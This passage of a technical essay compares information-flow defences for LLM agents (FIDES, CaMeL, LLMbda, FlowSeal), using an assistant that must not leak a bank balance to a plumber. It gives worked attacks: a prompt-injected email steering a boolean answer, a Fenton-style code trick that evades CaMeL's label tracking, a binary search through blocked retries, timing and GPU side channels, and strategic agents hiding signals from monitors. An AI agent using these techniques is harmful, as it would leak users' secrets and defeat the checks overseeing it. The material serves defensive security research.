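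By default, the product hides untrusted results from the main model, so the model would not have seen the fake message. But it doesn't hide trusted results, however confidential they are. The contents of `.env` would still enter the main model's context if the agent had some other reason to read the file. Secrets are therefore protected mostly at the tool that sends data out.

Three levels are easier to manage than sets of readers, but they allow fewer distinctions. An email tool with a single limit treats all recipients alike, so it cannot allow the balance to be sent to the accountant but not to the plumber. A developer could create a separate tool for each group of recipients, but this would quickly become tedious.

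The defaults for unlabelled data also matter. According to the announcement, the product treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public and describes this as failing closed. The documented default does fail closed against prompt injection, because a forgotten label makes the context untrusted and restricts what the agent can do. But it fails open for secrets, because if a developer forgets to label the bank tool, the program treats the balance as public and lets it go anywhere. Developers can change this default, and probably should for an agent with access to private data.

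### Channels that a tool check misses

Costa and colleagues tested a version of FIDES that checks policies only just before tool calls. They treat replies to the user and queries to the model as inconsequential, which is not always safe, since attacks on Copilot leaked data through replies. They note that FIDES can instead check every action the planner takes, including the final reply. An assistant whose answers appear in a browser needs this broader check, which must also count the destination of any link or image as a reader of the reply.

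Their tests did include a partial safeguard against leaks through links. An outgoing message failed the permitted-flow rule if it contained an untrusted link, even if its recipients were allowed to read the data. But the safeguard covered only tools that write or send, and a message that failed the rule could still go out if the decision to send it was trusted.

Queries to a model can also disclose secrets. If another company runs the quarantined model, that company receives everything the model reads. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example of an assistant that prepares a report from confidential records. If the assistant uses a hosted service to process the records, it needs permission both to read them and to disclose them to that service. A designer could apply this to FIDES by treating the quarantined model as a tool with its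 own list of readers.

Logs need similar care. The Microsoft product records policy decisions so that companies can audit them, but its documentation advises developers to limit what reaches logs and telemetry. If a log of blocked calls included their arguments, the log-storage firm would receive the data that the policy had kept from the plumber.

### Where to put the boundary

Zhou and Zhang compare systems by what they control and what those controls depend on. Some systems separate whole conversations or applications. AirGapAgent limits the private data that enters a conversation, while IsolateGPT gives each application its own context and mediates the messages between applications. Both depend on choosing the right data to share and keeping the contexts apart.

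Other systems, including FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, attach restrictions to individual values. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe CaMeL as a refinement of the two-model pattern in which the privileged model writes code. Zhou and Zhang explain that an interpreter then runs the code, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks policies at tool calls. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES planner can open a variable and change its plan, but its context then gets a stricter label.

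The plumber's case would look different under each approach:

| Boundary between | Example | The balance in the plumber's case | What has to be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Willison's two-model pattern | The planner could handle it by name only | No hidden text reaches the planner |
| Values | FIDES, CaMeL | Its label goes with it to the email tool | The labels and the rules for releasing data |
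| Conversations | AirGapAgent | The conversation that writes the email starts without it | The choice of data for each conversation |
| Applications | IsolateGPT | It stays in the banking application unless a message carries it out | The control of messages between applications |

Boundaries around conversations and applications are simpler to understand, and they work well when a task divides neatly, as the plumber's does once the user has picked a payment date. But if the banking application has a legitimate reason to send the balance to the email application, separation alone does not control what happens to the balance afterwards. Zhou and Zhang note that controlling data after it has been accessed requires tracking it. Value labels do this, but only if every tool assigns and propagates them correctly.

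Designers can also combine the approaches. FIDES does this when it sends a labelled variable to a quarantined model, because the separate conversation protects the planner and the label limits where the answer can go.

Garby and colleagues argue that FIDES and CaMeL are too rigid because they build the split between two models into the architecture. In their LLMbda language, the developer writes the separation into each program. A `fork` command makes a temporary copy of the conversation, lets the model work in the copy, then restores the original and returns only the labelled result. In one example, the program gives a model detailed instructions for extracting postcodes, then forks the conversation for each of three addresses. Each copy contains the instructions, but no address can affect how the model handles the others.

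An assistant could use the same command to read the plumber's invoice and return only the amount due. The amount would still be untrusted, but the invoice would never enter the main conversation. LLMbda gives each conversation a label that combines the labels of everything the program has sent to it. A `clear` command deletes the conversation and lowers its label. The label cannot drop below that of the data that led the program to clear the conversation, because the clearing itself could then reveal a secret.

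This flexibility gives developers more chances to forget a fork. If they do, the untrusted or secret data raises the label on the main conversation, and a policy check can block later calls that would break the rules. If the labels and policies are correct, the mistake would tend to leave the user's task unfinished rather than leak her data.

Zhou and Zhang also cover systems that carry restrictions across tasks and into the browser. GAAP keeps a history of disclosures from one task to the next, which could help when two emails that look harmless separately would together reveal the balance. SPIDES labels the elements of a web page and checks those labels when an agent types or clicks.

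Restrictions can disappear when data or permissions move between systems. In their survey, Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The agent's own policy records this correctly, but the credential it presents to the mail service only grants permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would still let the agent send anything to anyone. The survey's general condition is that the implementation must allow only effects that the approved policy permits. To meet it in this example, either the mail service must receive the limits on content and recipient, or another component must enforce them before the request arrives.

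A better plan may avoid the problem by never reading the secret. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent first look for a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. For example, an assistant could analyse the confidential records on the user's own computer instead of sending a larger dataset to a hosted service. A system that only removes unneeded permissions from the hosted plan would miss this option, because that plan might need every permission that remains.

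## What do these designs prove, and which leaks fall outside the proof?

FIDES can stop the assistant from emailing the bank balance to the plumber, but the payment date may still hint at it. Suppose the assistant has stored two drafts, one offering payment today and the other at the end of the month, and the plumber is allowed to read both. The assistant looks up the balance and sends the draft that fits it. The permitted-flow rule lets the email through because it checks only the draft's label.

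This is an *implicit flow*, in which the choice of a branch or an action reveals information that isn't in the data sent. Costa and colleagues deliberately chose a guarantee that doesn't cover such flows.

### Explicit secrecy

Their guarantee is *explicit secrecy*, which is meant to rule out direct copying of secrets but not inference from which actions the assistant took. Let d be the datastore, meaning everything that the tools can read or change. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two datastores have the same public contents, whatever their secrets. (L stands for "low", the traditional word for public data.) Each tool call may change the datastore, and g is the function that applies all the calls from one run in order. Explicit secrecy requires the following for every run from d₁, finished or not, and for every d₂:

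if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

The test replays the same tool calls on different secrets. Noninterference instead lets the assistant start again and make its own choices:

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g₁(d₁) =_L g₂(d₂)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the calls that the assistant actually makes from each starting point.

Suppose the balance is £4,210 in d₁ and £40 in d₂. The assistant sends the draft that says "today" when it starts from d₁. Replaying that call on d₂ sends the same draft, so explicit secrecy holds. Noninterference fails because an assistant starting from d₂ would have sent the other draft. A tool that looked up the balance itself and copied it into the plumber's inbox would fail both tests, since the replay would deliver "£40" instead of "£4,210".

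Costa and colleagues also define explicit secrecy in terms of what an observer knows. Before the run, the observer cannot tell d₁ from any other datastore with the same public contents. Explicit secrecy holds if the observer still cannot rule out any of these datastores after seeing the visible effects of g. The definition ignores anything the observer could infer from the assistant's choice of those calls.

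The replay also keeps the arguments of each call fixed. Read literally, the formula therefore accepts a planner that reads the balance and types "£4,210" into an email, because the replay sends the same text whatever the balance is. FIDES would still block this email under permitted flow, since the typed text inherits the secret label of the context, so its label check is stricter here than the formal property. Garby and colleagues criticise explicit secrecy on similar grounds, calling it weakest where data and control are interchangeable. This describes an AI agent fairly well, since whatever the planner reads can affect what it does next.

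### Why FIDES settles for less

Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because, in practice, it would forbid any tool call that might write public data after a call that might have read a secret. Once the assistant had checked the balance, it could not email the plumber at all. They call explicit secrecy a practical compromise and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, have adopted it.

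The compromise does not cover what an observer could infer from the sequence of tool calls, their timing, or the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues expect the leak through the agent's decisions to be limited, but its size depends on how many decisions an observer can see. A choice between two drafts reveals at most one bit. If the assistant chose between two websites ten times, and the balance determined each choice, an observer could distinguish up to 1,024 cases.

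Their formal definition also assumes a deterministic model, which always gives the same reply to the same conversation, so it does not directly cover a secret that only makes one wording more likely than another. The 2025 paper defines explicit secrecy formally but argues only informally that the planning loop enforces it.

### An assignment that never runs

CaMeL, in which a privileged model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives, has a different kind of guarantee. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe it as *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still decide which branch of the plan the program takes, which they call branch steering and do not count as a violation.

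Control-flow integrity does not protect secrets by itself, because a plan can branch on a secret such as the balance, so CaMeL also tracks labels. *PolicySniff* (2026), a study of leaks through shared graphics processors, reports that CaMeL's designers considered several implicit flows, including web requests that are sent only under some condition. In a strict mode, CaMeL applies a condition's label to the actions that depend on that condition.

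Consider the attack in which injected code emails "rich!" if the balance exceeds some threshold. Garby and colleagues say that CaMeL blocks the direct version. The program reaches the email command only after testing the balance, so the command runs under a secret label. (The label on the current point in a program, which records what data led there, is called the *program-counter label*.)

But the program can take a detour through two variables. Garby and colleagues adapt a trick that Fenton described in 1974, which one can write as follows:

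```
1  tmp = True
2  rich = True
3  if balance > 1000: tmp = False
4  if tmp: rich = False
5  if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

The monitor gives a variable a secret label when the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret. Here is what happens for two balances:

| Lines | Balance is £4,210 | Balance is £40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | `tmp` and `rich` are True and public | `tmp` and `rich` are True and public |
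| 3 | The assignment runs; `tmp` becomes False and secret | The program skips the assignment; `tmp` stays True and public |
| 4 | The program skips the assignment; `rich` stays True and public | The assignment runs; `rich` becomes False and public |
| 5 | The email goes out | No email goes out |

In the first run, `rich` is still True because the balance kept line 4 from changing it, so its label should be secret. But the monitor changes labels only when an assignment runs, and the one on line 4 did not. In the second run that assignment runs, but under a public condition, because line 3 left `tmp` unchanged. In both runs `rich` ends up public, and its value reveals whether the balance is over £1,000.

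Each label looks reasonable within its own run, but comparing the two runs, as noninterference does, reveals the leak.

One remedy is to check the code before it runs, when both branches can be examined. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, in which an agent writes programs in Scala and the compiler checks them. A function that handles classified data cannot print, write files, use the network or change anything outside itself. If the balance were classified, the assignment on line 3 should fail this check, because it changes a variable outside the function.

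LLMbda keeps the checks at run time but uses a stricter rule, *no high upgrade*, which forbids a program from changing public state inside a branch that depends on a secret. A monitor with this rule would stop the program above at line 3 when the balance is £4,210. When the balance is £40, the program would finish without sending an email.

LLMbda has no variables that a program can reassign in this way, but a conversation with a model can serve the same purpose. In one test, a program was written to tell the model to remember that x was false, then tell it to set x to true if a secret was true, and finally ask for the value of x. The interpreter stopped the program before it could send the second message, because the conversation was still public. The rule applies even if the program never asks for x, so it also blocks some harmless programs.

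Garby and colleagues found another gap in CaMeL's tracking, which treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a string literal. If an assistant put the plumber's text into a template, the text could lose the warning that it is untrusted. These examples are flaws in the tracking rules, not reports of attacks on real users. An attack would require CaMeL's privileged model to write a program that triggers them, and that model normally does not read the attacker's text. Still, the examples show that CaMeL's tracking cannot guarantee secrecy for every program the model might write.

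### Asking again after a blocked run

Stopping a program can reveal a secret. Suppose a program tries to send a forbidden email only if the balance is at least some threshold. Anyone who can find out whether the monitor blocked the program learns whether the balance reaches the threshold. This leaks only one bit, and Garby and colleagues point out that most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of that size.

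CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that does not track labels. When a program fails, the loop requests another from the privileged model. The new program starts with clean labels, even though it may depend on the error from the previous one. Each program can therefore test something different about the same secret.

Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find a balance that is a whole number of pounds below 1,048,576, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The first attempt tests whether the balance is at least £524,288, and each later one halves the remaining range. For a balance of £4,210, the first seven answers are no. The eighth attempt tests for at least £4,096, and the answer is yes. That leaves 4,096 possible values, and twelve more answers identify the balance. A further attempt could then send the number as public data, since it would also start with clean labels.

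This attack needs something that picks the thresholds and remembers the answers. An honest model correcting a syntax error would be unlikely to do either. CaMeL's designers censored errors to reduce the information they could carry, but Garby and colleagues note that this gives no formal guarantee. Capping retries would also help, because each attempt leaks only about one bit.

Garby and colleagues avoid the problem in Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, by moving the retries to a practice stage. The model writes a program, which runs on made-up bank records. Reading a file returns placeholder text, and sending money does nothing. Errors go back to the model. When practice ends, the model writes a final version to run on the real data. Practice errors cannot reveal the real balance because the practice programs have no access to it.

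This means the agent cannot repair a fault that appears only with real data. Practice runs also do not raise information-flow errors, so a program may pass all of them and still break a policy when it runs on real data.

### A theorem for every program

According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, another weakness in CaMeL is that values lose their markers once they enter a model's conversation, for instance through printing or summarising. TACIT avoids this by never giving the agent the plain text of classified data. LLMbda lets the model read the data but labels the conversation as well as each value.

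The model's reply takes the conversation's label. If the reply is code, the interpreter runs it with that label on its program counter. A model that has read the balance can write any code, but everything the code computes will be labeled secret, and the code cannot add anything to a public conversation.

This is why the main theorem of Garby and colleagues can cover every program in the language, including programs that ask a model for code and run it. The theorem holds even if the model is dishonest or incompetent, and however the parser interprets a malicious reply. By comparison, they say, the guarantee for FIDES applies to one agent loop with a fixed control structure, though its tools can vary. CaMeL is more flexible but has no comparable theorem, and its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for future work.

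They prove a property called *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. "Probabilistic" means that the property concerns the probability of each visible outcome. "Termination-insensitive" means that secrets may affect whether a run finishes. A run that gets stuck because it broke a policy counts as unfinished, like one that loops forever.

Let μ(o) be the chance that a run finishes with visible outcome o for one value of the secret, and let ν(o) be the chance for another value. These chances may add up to less than 1, with unfinished runs making up the rest. The theorem guarantees that some set of chances ω exists, also adding up to at most 1, such that for every o:

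μ(o) ≤ ω(o) and ν(o) ≤ ω(o)

In other words, one could make the two sets of outcomes identical just by letting more runs finish. Suppose an assistant opens its emails in one of two ways:

| Result | Balance is £40 | Balance is £4,210 | A possible ω |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens with "Happy to confirm" | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Opens some other way | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Does not finish | 10% | 0% | |

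The property allows this difference because the missing 10% of runs could account for it. If every run finished and the low-balance figures were 50% and 50%, ω would have to be at least 60% and 50%. These add up to more than 100%, so no such ω exists and the theorem rules that program out. For programs that always finish, the property requires exactly equal probabilities.

Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compares only the runs that finish, but found that it was wrong. In the table, "Happy to confirm" makes up about 56% of the finished runs for the low balance and 60% for the high one. Under that definition, the program would count as leaky even though unfinished runs can explain the whole gap.

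They also prove a limit on how far the outcomes can differ. The statistical distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the chances of each finished outcome, is at most the average chance of not finishing. Both are 5% in the table. An agent that rarely gets stuck therefore leaks little through the probabilities of its final results.

The proof uses a second interpreter that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes one the observer may not see, and substitutes an empty value. This interpreter is at least as likely as the real one to reach each visible outcome, because skipping removes opportunities to get stuck. It also produces the same visible results whatever the secret is, because it never uses the secret. The probabilities of its visible outcomes add up to at most 1, so they can serve as ω.

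### What termination-insensitivity leaves open

Retries remain dangerous despite the theorem. If a program outside LLMbda detects that a run was blocked and restarts it, the program can search for the balance as CaMeL's loop could. Randori is safer because its retry loop is inside the language.

The theorem also compares only finished states, but a real email leaves immediately. Suppose a program sends the plumber numbered messages, one for each £1,000 range the balance could fall in, and after each message runs a check that gets stuck if the balance is in that range. The last number to arrive gives the balance to within £1,000, even though the run never finishes. Garby and colleagues cite a 2008 paper on this kind of leak, *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, by Askarov, Hunt, Sabelfeld and Sands. Holding all outgoing messages until the run succeeds would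 prevent this version of the leak, but the assistant would be slower and could not wait for a reply halfway through a task.

### What machine checking adds

Garby and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. The checking is useful because the proof has many cases. The imaginary interpreter alone has 76 rules, and a person could easily overlook a mistake in one of them.

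They also wrote LLMbda's working interpreter in Lean and proved that its results follow the mathematical definition of the language. Without such a proof, a theorem about the language could be correct while the interpreter is faulty. CaMeL's rules are fully specified only in its Python code, which makes them hard to audit.

Lean cannot prove anything about the remote model. The proof treats the model as a source of random replies, each depending only on the current conversation. The code that contacts the model is outside the proof. If a provider's service remembered earlier conversations, the model might still be able to use a secret after the conversation containing it was cleared in LLMbda.

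In a second theorem, Garby and colleagues prove that an LLMbda program can endorse untrusted data, or relabel it as trusted, without weakening the protection of secrets. Endorsement can still weaken protection against malicious instructions. In the two successful attacks on Randori in their tests, the agent endorsed a file that contained a fraudulent payment request. The theorem still held because the program had explicitly marked the file as trusted.

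### Assumptions that remain

Every guarantee here depends on correct labels. LLMbda treats unlabeled data as trusted and public, so a forgotten label can expose a secret, as it can in Microsoft's product. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it. If the classifier made a mistake, the planner would enforce its policies using the wrong label. The EchoLeak attackers got past a classifier of this kind.

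The guarantees also need *complete mediation*, meaning that every relevant action has to pass through the checks. CaMeL's retry loop shows what can happen when part of a system bypasses them. LLMbda's developers still have to put a check in every tool that sends data or does something consequential. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their model places all data sources inside the program, and that a better one would include general interaction with outside tools. In their tests, a layer of Python code passed the simulated bank's state into LLMbda and copied the result back. The theorem did not cover that layer, and a deployed assistant would need similar connections to real banks and mail servers.

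Each proof covers only the observations in its formal model. LLMbda's observer sees values and conversations with permitted labels, but not how long a program runs or how many times it calls the language model. A program could make one call when the balance is low and ten when it is high, then return the same public answer. This would not violate the theorem, although anyone who could count the calls would learn whether the balance was high or low. The company that runs the language model could count them, but the theorem treats the language model as part of the system rather than as an observer.

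*PolicySniff* shows that information can leak through observations that a label check does not control. The observer runs its own work on the same graphics processor as the victim's model and measures that work while the model handles a fixed task. These measurements carry information about which policy the victim's system has cached. The observer does not need to inject code or see any tool calls. CaMeL's interpreter prevents the timing leak its designers considered by giving programs no access to a clock, but this observer takes its own measurements.

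## When something must be released, does limiting it to a few bits limit the harm?

The plumber needs a payment date, and the choice of date may reveal something about the user's balance. Lampson described the same problem for a customer who runs someone else's service on confidential data. The service's owner has a right to see the bill but not the data, and the service could encode the data in the amount billed.

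Suppose the customer cannot check the bill exactly, but would question anything outside £100.00 to £110.23. The service can then choose among 1,024 amounts, enough to encode any ten-bit message. If she insists on whole pounds, only 11 amounts remain. If the price is fixed in advance, the amount carries no information.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) summarises Lampson's advice as removing such a channel if possible, and otherwise reducing its capacity as far as the system's usefulness allows. Removal is sometimes easy, as when the customer works out the bill herself and the owner accepts or rejects it, which is how modern procurement works. But if the billing code sits inside a complicated proprietary program, she may be unable to run it or check its result. She can then only limit the leak to the capacity of one bill multiplied by the number of bills.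 A channel's *residual capacity* is the number of bits that can still pass after all restrictions.

*Declassification* is the deliberate release of restricted information that the policy permits. Designers of AI agents have tried restricting the type of the released value, requiring the programmer to write each release into the code, and having a separate model judge the output.

### Restricting the type of the answer

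When a FIDES planner sends hidden data to a quarantined model, it can specify what type of answer the model may return. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A boolean is a yes or no, an enumeration is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. *Constrained decoding* enforces the type by letting the model generate only text that fits the required format. The type then becomes part of the label, so a yes or no drawn from an untrusted public email is labeled ((untrusted, public), bool). A policy can allow that value in a decision where it would forbid an untrusted string.

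For example, suppose the user asks the assistant to read her last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only a boolean answer.
3. The planner inspects the answer and learns one bit.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
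5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An injected instruction can change the one-bit answer in step 2, and so determine whether a calendar event is created. It cannot give the planner new instructions, because one bit is too small to contain them. But this limit applies only to the planner's decision. The details extracted in step 4 can contain far more than one bit, so a malicious email could add the attacker as a participant. The calendar tool therefore needs its own check on who receives the invitation.

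The same types can limit the release of secrets. A quarantined model could read the balance and the invoice and return only whether the user can pay. *APPA* also relies on restricted exits. Costa and colleagues did not test constrained decoding because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it, so their results do not show how well it works.

### Writing the release into the program

Garby and colleagues object that when a policy lets small values through automatically, nobody looking at a run can tell an intended release from a leak of the same type. In LLMbda, the programmer has to write each relabelling explicitly, so a reviewer can find it.

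Garby and colleagues give the example of an assistant that replies to an email and uses a category, such as "general", as the subject line. A quarantined model reads the email and picks the category. The result is untrusted, so the email tool would reject it as a subject. The program first maps the result onto a fixed list of categories, then uses the `endorse` command to relabel it as trusted. If the list has n entries, an attacker can influence the subject by at most log₂ n bits. The mapping is essential because `endorse` alone would accept whatever text the model returned. They also sketch a `bounded_endorse` that enforces the size limit, but they do not formally define what it achieves.

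Endorsement changes only the integrity half of a label:

(untrusted, secret) → (trusted, secret)

They note that exchanging the two halves gives a command for declassification:

(untrusted, secret) → (untrusted, public)

They prove that endorsing data does not weaken the protection of secrets. The theorem then applies in reverse, so declassifying data does not weaken the protection against untrusted influence. An assistant could therefore release a fact from a malicious invoice without starting to trust the invoice.

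An attacker also gains nothing by getting an `endorse` command into code generated from untrusted data. The command's result can be no more trusted than the context it runs in, so it stays untrusted.

This theorem, however, does not limit how many bits are released. A program that declassifies an entire medical file satisfies it just as well as one that declassifies a single yes-or-no answer. The explicit command shows reviewers where a release happens, but they still have to decide whether it is too large.

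### Asking another model to judge the output

Many useful outputs, such as a reply to a colleague, will not fit into a short list of values. FlowSeal, a system that Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, describe, releases free text if a separate model judges it safe:

1. The system registers sensitive records in advance, along with their owners and the people authorised to receive them.
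2. When the agent reads data, the program notes which protected records it has seen.
3. Ordinary code intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. It allows trusted recipients, refuses blocked ones and sends the output for everyone else to a checker.
4. The checker is a language model that sees only the relevant protected records and the proposed output. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED and gives no explanation.

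The checker never sees the conversation with the person requesting information. Many defences instead rely on the agent to detect that someone is trying to get private data, even though that person controls much of what the agent reads.

In one attack by Shim and colleagues, the attacker shares a page that mixes true and false entries about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The entries that remain are the true ones, so each entry can reveal one bit even though the agent writes nothing secret. When the only defence was a prompt telling the agent to verify identities and obtain consent, 75.6% of the sensitive items leaked, compared with 2.3% with FlowSeal.

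Across all the simulated attacks, FlowSeal's leak rate ranged from 0% to 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the other defences, which leaked over half the items in the deletion attack. Shim and colleagues also ran the deletion attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where FlowSeal's measured leak rate was 0% and a rival defence's was 34.7%. But that test counted a leak only when a sensitive fact appeared word for word, so it may have missed leaks through paraphrase, which is the checker's main weakness.

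FlowSeal proves that no output derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof shows that every outgoing call passes through the interceptor, but whether a particular secret stays private still depends on the checker, which is a fallible model.

To find out how much the checker contributed, Shim and colleagues replaced it with a fixed answer and repeated an attack that disguises a request for secrets as work on a shared document:

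| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

(The agent completed no tasks with "always BLOCKED" partly because every recipient was unknown and the simulated data owner ignored requests for permission.)

FlowSeal also withheld information that the owner was willing to share. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, the agent disclosed 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the agent asking for consent less often.

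FlowSeal's tests exclude prompt injection, so they do not show whether an attacker could get text into the output that misleads the checker. They also omit an attack the paper mentions, in which someone splits a protected fact across several messages that each look harmless. This attack exploits the fact that FlowSeal judges what a message means but does not limit how much information it can carry. A FIDES boolean, by contrast, carries one bit whatever it means.

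### How many bits an answer can carry

A choice among N values carries at most log₂ N bits:

| Released value | Possible values | Maximum information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or an error | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A payment date in the next 30 days | 30 | 4.9 bits |
| A bill from £100.00 to £110.23 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A six-digit login code | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| A string of 100 lower-case letters | 26¹⁰⁰ | 470 bits |

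An error counts as a possible output value if the observer can detect it. CaMeL's retries could leak a secret this way. The actual leak is often smaller than the maximum. For example, if the assistant answers the same yes-or-no question about an unchanged balance twice, the second answer reveals nothing new.

Over several answers, the possibilities multiply and the bits add up. Twenty three-way answers can carry

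20 × log₂ 3 ≈ 31.7 bits

which is enough to single out one of 3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion possibilities. A twenty-first answer would raise this to about 10.5 billion, more than the number of people alive. To get that much from the answers, each question must split the remaining possibilities into three roughly equal groups. An attacker who can choose each question after seeing the previous answer could come close.

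### Budgets that span sessions

A designer might let the assistant release ten bits about the balance in each session. The search through CaMeL's retries found the balance with only twenty yes-or-no answers, so two sessions would be enough to leak it. A budget that resets each session slows the leak but doesn't limit the total.

Dividing a task among agents causes the same problem. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. Her agent delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one, so together they can buy two. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before acting. Checking the limit and making the reservation must happen in a single step, or two agents could both claim the last item.

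An information budget could work similarly. Before releasing an answer, the program would subtract the answer's capacity from the budget remaining for that secret. If a connection failed and the program could not tell whether the answer had arrived, it would count the bits as used, just as Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping track of an item that may already have been bought. Unlike a purchase, the answer could not be refunded, because the recipient cannot return the information.

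Deciding what the budget should cover is harder. If the plumber and an electrician can each learn ten bits about the user's balance, they can pool their answers, so one budget has to cover everyone who might cooperate. It should also cover related secrets, because an answer about the user's monthly spending may reveal something about her balance. The budget for a changing fact can perhaps refill over time, since last year's balance is a poor guide to today's, but the budget for a fixed fact such as a date of birth should never reset.

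A strict lifetime budget would eventually stop the assistant from answering legitimate questions. GAAP's history of disclosures across tasks would help track how much of the budget has been used, but someone still has to decide which earlier answers concerned the same secret.

### When one bit is enough

Even a perfect budget limits only the amount of information released. Schroeder de Witt argues that this need not limit the harm when the sender and receiver can reason strategically, as AI agents might.

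A conventional billing program that leaks part of a customer's file does not choose her credit score over an arbitrary fragment, but a strategic sender can work out which fact would do her the most damage and use the whole channel for that fact. If the sender and receiver both know enough about the world, they may settle on the same obvious choice, called a *Schelling point* in game theory, without communicating. The message then only has to carry the fact's value, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

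Consider a diagnosis that 1% of people have. Entropy measures the average uncertainty about the answer:

H = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

The figure is small because an observer who always guessed "no" would be right 99% of the time. A yes-or-no channel carries up to one bit, about twelve times what the diagnosis requires. Although the average leak is tiny, a reliable "yes" for a person who has the diagnosis takes the observer from 1% to certainty.

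Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is in one sense efficient compression, which Lampson's problem already allowed for, but he is concerned that the sender chooses what to preserve according to the damage it will do. He also acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow, who study how much programs leak, already have measures that depend on what the adversary gains. But he says their models take the adversary's aims as given, whereas strategic agents may choose the most damaging fact themselves. This difference seems modest if the designer already knows that the diagnosis is the fact to protect, but it matters more when nobody has worked out which fact in a file would be the most damaging.

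Prompt injection makes the attack easier because the sender and receiver no longer have to arrive at the same choice independently. Suppose a quarantined model has an untrusted email and a medical file in its context, and the planner asks whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker could put an instruction in the email to answer according to the diagnosis instead. The answer would still be a valid boolean, and if the attacker could see whether a calendar event appeared, they would learn the diagnosis.

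A single bit can also trigger a much larger release. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks whether a draft is approved for external release. The answer is only "yes" or "no", but a "yes" from a source with no authority to approve it could send out the entire draft. The program therefore has to check whether the source is allowed to decide, as well as the format of the answer.

### Three conditions that connect bits to harm

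Schroeder de Witt does not claim that limits on capacity are wrong or useless. His claim is that a designer can draw a conclusion about harm from them only by showing at least one of the following:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The residual capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

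Ordinary code can satisfy the condition on strategy. For example, a short program that compares the balance with the invoice will not report a diagnosis instead. It is harder to show that a language model satisfies the condition, because there is no complete specification to check its behaviour against. Capable agents may also be able to hide signals in messages that look ordinary, so finding no signals is only weak evidence that there are none.

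It is difficult to show that models share no knowledge when they have learned a great deal about the same world. Schroeder de Witt cites early evidence that language models can settle on common choices without communicating, though he ran no experiments of his own.

For the diagnosis, the capacity condition requires a channel that carries less than 0.08 bits. A program could meet this condition by randomly giving the wrong yes-or-no answer slightly more than a third of the time. A "yes" would then raise the probability of the diagnosis only from 1% to about 2%, but an answer this unreliable would be nearly useless for any honest purpose. Repetition also weakens the protection. If the program answered the same question twenty times, randomizing each answer independently, it would typically say "yes" thirteen or fourteen times for someone with the diagnosis, which would raise the probability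 to roughly 40% or 70%, respectively.

Even a single use of the channel can fully reveal an unlucky person's diagnosis. For example, a channel might send a signal for 14% of people with the diagnosis and stay silent for everyone else. Its capacity is about 0.078 bits, so it meets the condition, yet anyone who sees the signal knows for certain that the person has the diagnosis. Keeping the capacity below the entropy prevents the channel from transmitting the diagnosis reliably, but does not rule out an occasional complete disclosure. A designer worried about the worst case needs to limit how much any single output can change an observer's beliefs.

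Schroeder de Witt also considers the objection that more capable models would make better monitors. He replies that better monitoring mostly helps the defender control the amount of information, while more capable agents get better at choosing which information to send. This seems too pessimistic about monitors that check meaning. FlowSeal's checker compares an output with the protected records, and a more capable checker would presumably catch more paraphrases. It would still have little evidence of a leak if the entire output were a plausible "yes".

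### When the harm is spread over a long record

Limiting capacity works much better when an attacker needs most of a large record. Suppose a company wants to protect 50,000 customers' phone numbers, each with ten random digits, for a total of about 1.66 million bits. An attacker who received twenty yes-or-no answers a day would need about 227 years to obtain them all. The sender could start with the most valuable numbers, but twenty bits a day is less than one phone number a day. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the usual reasoning about capacity holds when harm is diffuse in this way.

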